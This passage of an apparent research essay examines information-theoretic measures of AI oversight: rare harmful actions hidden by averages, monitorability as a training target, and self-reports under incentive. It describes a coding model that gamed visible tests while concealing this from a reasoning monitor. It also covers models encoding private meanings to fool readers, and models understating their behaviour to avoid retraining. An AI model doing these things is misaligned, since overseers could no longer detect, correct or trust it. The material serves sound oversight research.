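$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

with the information in nats. If the reasoning contains no information about the property, reading it can't help. But 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, could raise accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, so a small number of bits may still be useful.

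### Why averages hide rare actions

All these measures are averages over many cases, and the actions that worry overseers most may be very rare. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 cases. The entropy of that action is

$$0.0001\log_2 10{,}000+0.9999\log_2\frac{1}{0.9999}\approx 0.0015\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose a test covers this action and an ordinary yes-or-no choice with 1 bit of entropy. A model that predicts the ordinary choice perfectly but never predicts the harmful action still gets 99.85% of the available information. If the model handles ten million requests a day, it will take the harmful action about 1,000 times a day.

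Log loss barely penalises a badly wrong forecast of a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 cases and the model puts the probability at one in a million, its average log loss is only 0.0005 bits higher than if it had forecast the true rate. Accuracy is no better, since a model that always predicts "no" is right 99.99% of the time.

Weighting cases by harm would make a rare, harmful action count for more in the score, but it would also change which forecast scores best. If the model takes the action in one of every 10,000 cases, and each of those cases counts 10,000 times as much as any other, the action carries about half the total weight. The best-scoring forecast is then about 50%, and a forecaster who honestly says one in 10,000 would do much worse.

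This problem disappears if the weight depends only on the prompt, for example on whether the model has access to a bank account, and not on what the model does next. The true probability is then still the best forecast. However, people who disagree about how bad an outcome is will choose different weights and get different scores.

Researchers can also measure self-prediction on high-stakes prompts separately. Suppose the harmful action is possible in only one prompt in 1,000, and the model takes it in 10% of those. Among these prompts, the action has 0.47 bits of entropy, and 1,000 of them would produce about 100 examples. Getting that many from ordinary prompts would take about a million. However, researchers have to know which prompts are high-stakes, and they may not think of the situation that turns out to matter. A model that recognises a collection of dangerous prompts as a test may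 also behave differently.

Reporting the worst case alongside the average also helps. The forecast of one in a million adds almost nothing to the average surprise, but when the action does occur, the surprise is about 20 bits. A developer who publishes the largest surprises, or the results for the worst group of prompts, would make this failure visible. With many small groups, though, some will look bad by chance. No summary can reveal an action that never occurred during testing. It takes about 30,000 representative prompts without a case to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

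### What happens when the score becomes a training target

A good score is useful evidence until developers train a model to achieve it. The model may then raise its score without becoming easier to oversee, as some agents do by becoming monotonous or carrying out their own predictions.

Anwar and colleagues have tried using bits as a training target, though for written reasoning and not for self-prediction. In Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the model answers each prompt $n$ times, and the reward for attempt $i$, with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, is

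$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. It is zero if all the attempts' reasoning makes the output equally likely. Because the average can rise while the least informative reasoning stays as it was, the researchers cap the reward for the top quarter of attempts, so training concentrates on the rest.

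The method was tried on a coding model that often cheated by writing code that passed only the tests it could see, without revealing this in its reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for writing more reasoning raised the share caught to only 3.9%. So the training target can make cheating easier to detect, although the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

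The method includes a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without it, a model could raise its score by giving words private meanings, so that the reasoning would determine the output but be uninformative to a human reader. With the penalty removed, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

More information about the output is also not necessarily information about what matters. For output $O$ and a property $Y$ of that output, such as whether it is harmful, Anwar and colleagues' earlier paper splits the target into two parts:

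$$I(Z;O\mid X)=I(Z;Y\mid X)+I(Z;O\mid X,Y)$$

Training could add several bits of information about an answer's wording to the reasoning, and none about whether the answer is harmful. In the experiments, the monitor's accuracy generally rose with the amount of information, but this is not guaranteed.

A rising score may also mean either that the model has begun to reveal a strategy it was already using, or that it has switched to a different strategy that is easier to read. Anwar and colleagues call these revelation and replacement, and their target doesn't favour either. Replacement can be good if the new strategy is better, but it doesn't show that the model would have revealed the old one.

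They give the model no feedback from any monitor, so it can't learn to satisfy a particular one. They also acknowledge that no training target can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning. It would be sensible to keep some measures out of training and use those as evidence.

### What a model could report and what it will report

The information in a model's hidden states limits what it can report about its future actions. If those states contain 0 bits about an action, the model can't predict it, however honest it is. A high measurement means that an accurate report may be possible, but doesn't show whether the model will give one.

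Log loss, unlike mutual information, penalises false statements, but this encourages accurate reports only from a forecaster that is trying to score well. Suppose the model with the rare harmful action can identify exactly which prompts make the action possible and predict how often it will take it. If it claims a probability of one in a million for every prompt, its log loss is only 0.0015 bits per prompt higher than if it had reported accurately. A penalty that small could easily fail to deter a model with a reason to hide the action.

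To test honesty, researchers would have to keep the model's knowledge the same and vary its incentive to report falsely. They could ask the same question about the same behaviour, but warn the model in half of the runs that a truthful "yes" will lead to retraining. If its statements carry 0.4 bits of information about its behaviour without the warning and 0.1 bits with it, the model could have reported at least 0.3 bits more than it did in the runs with the warning.
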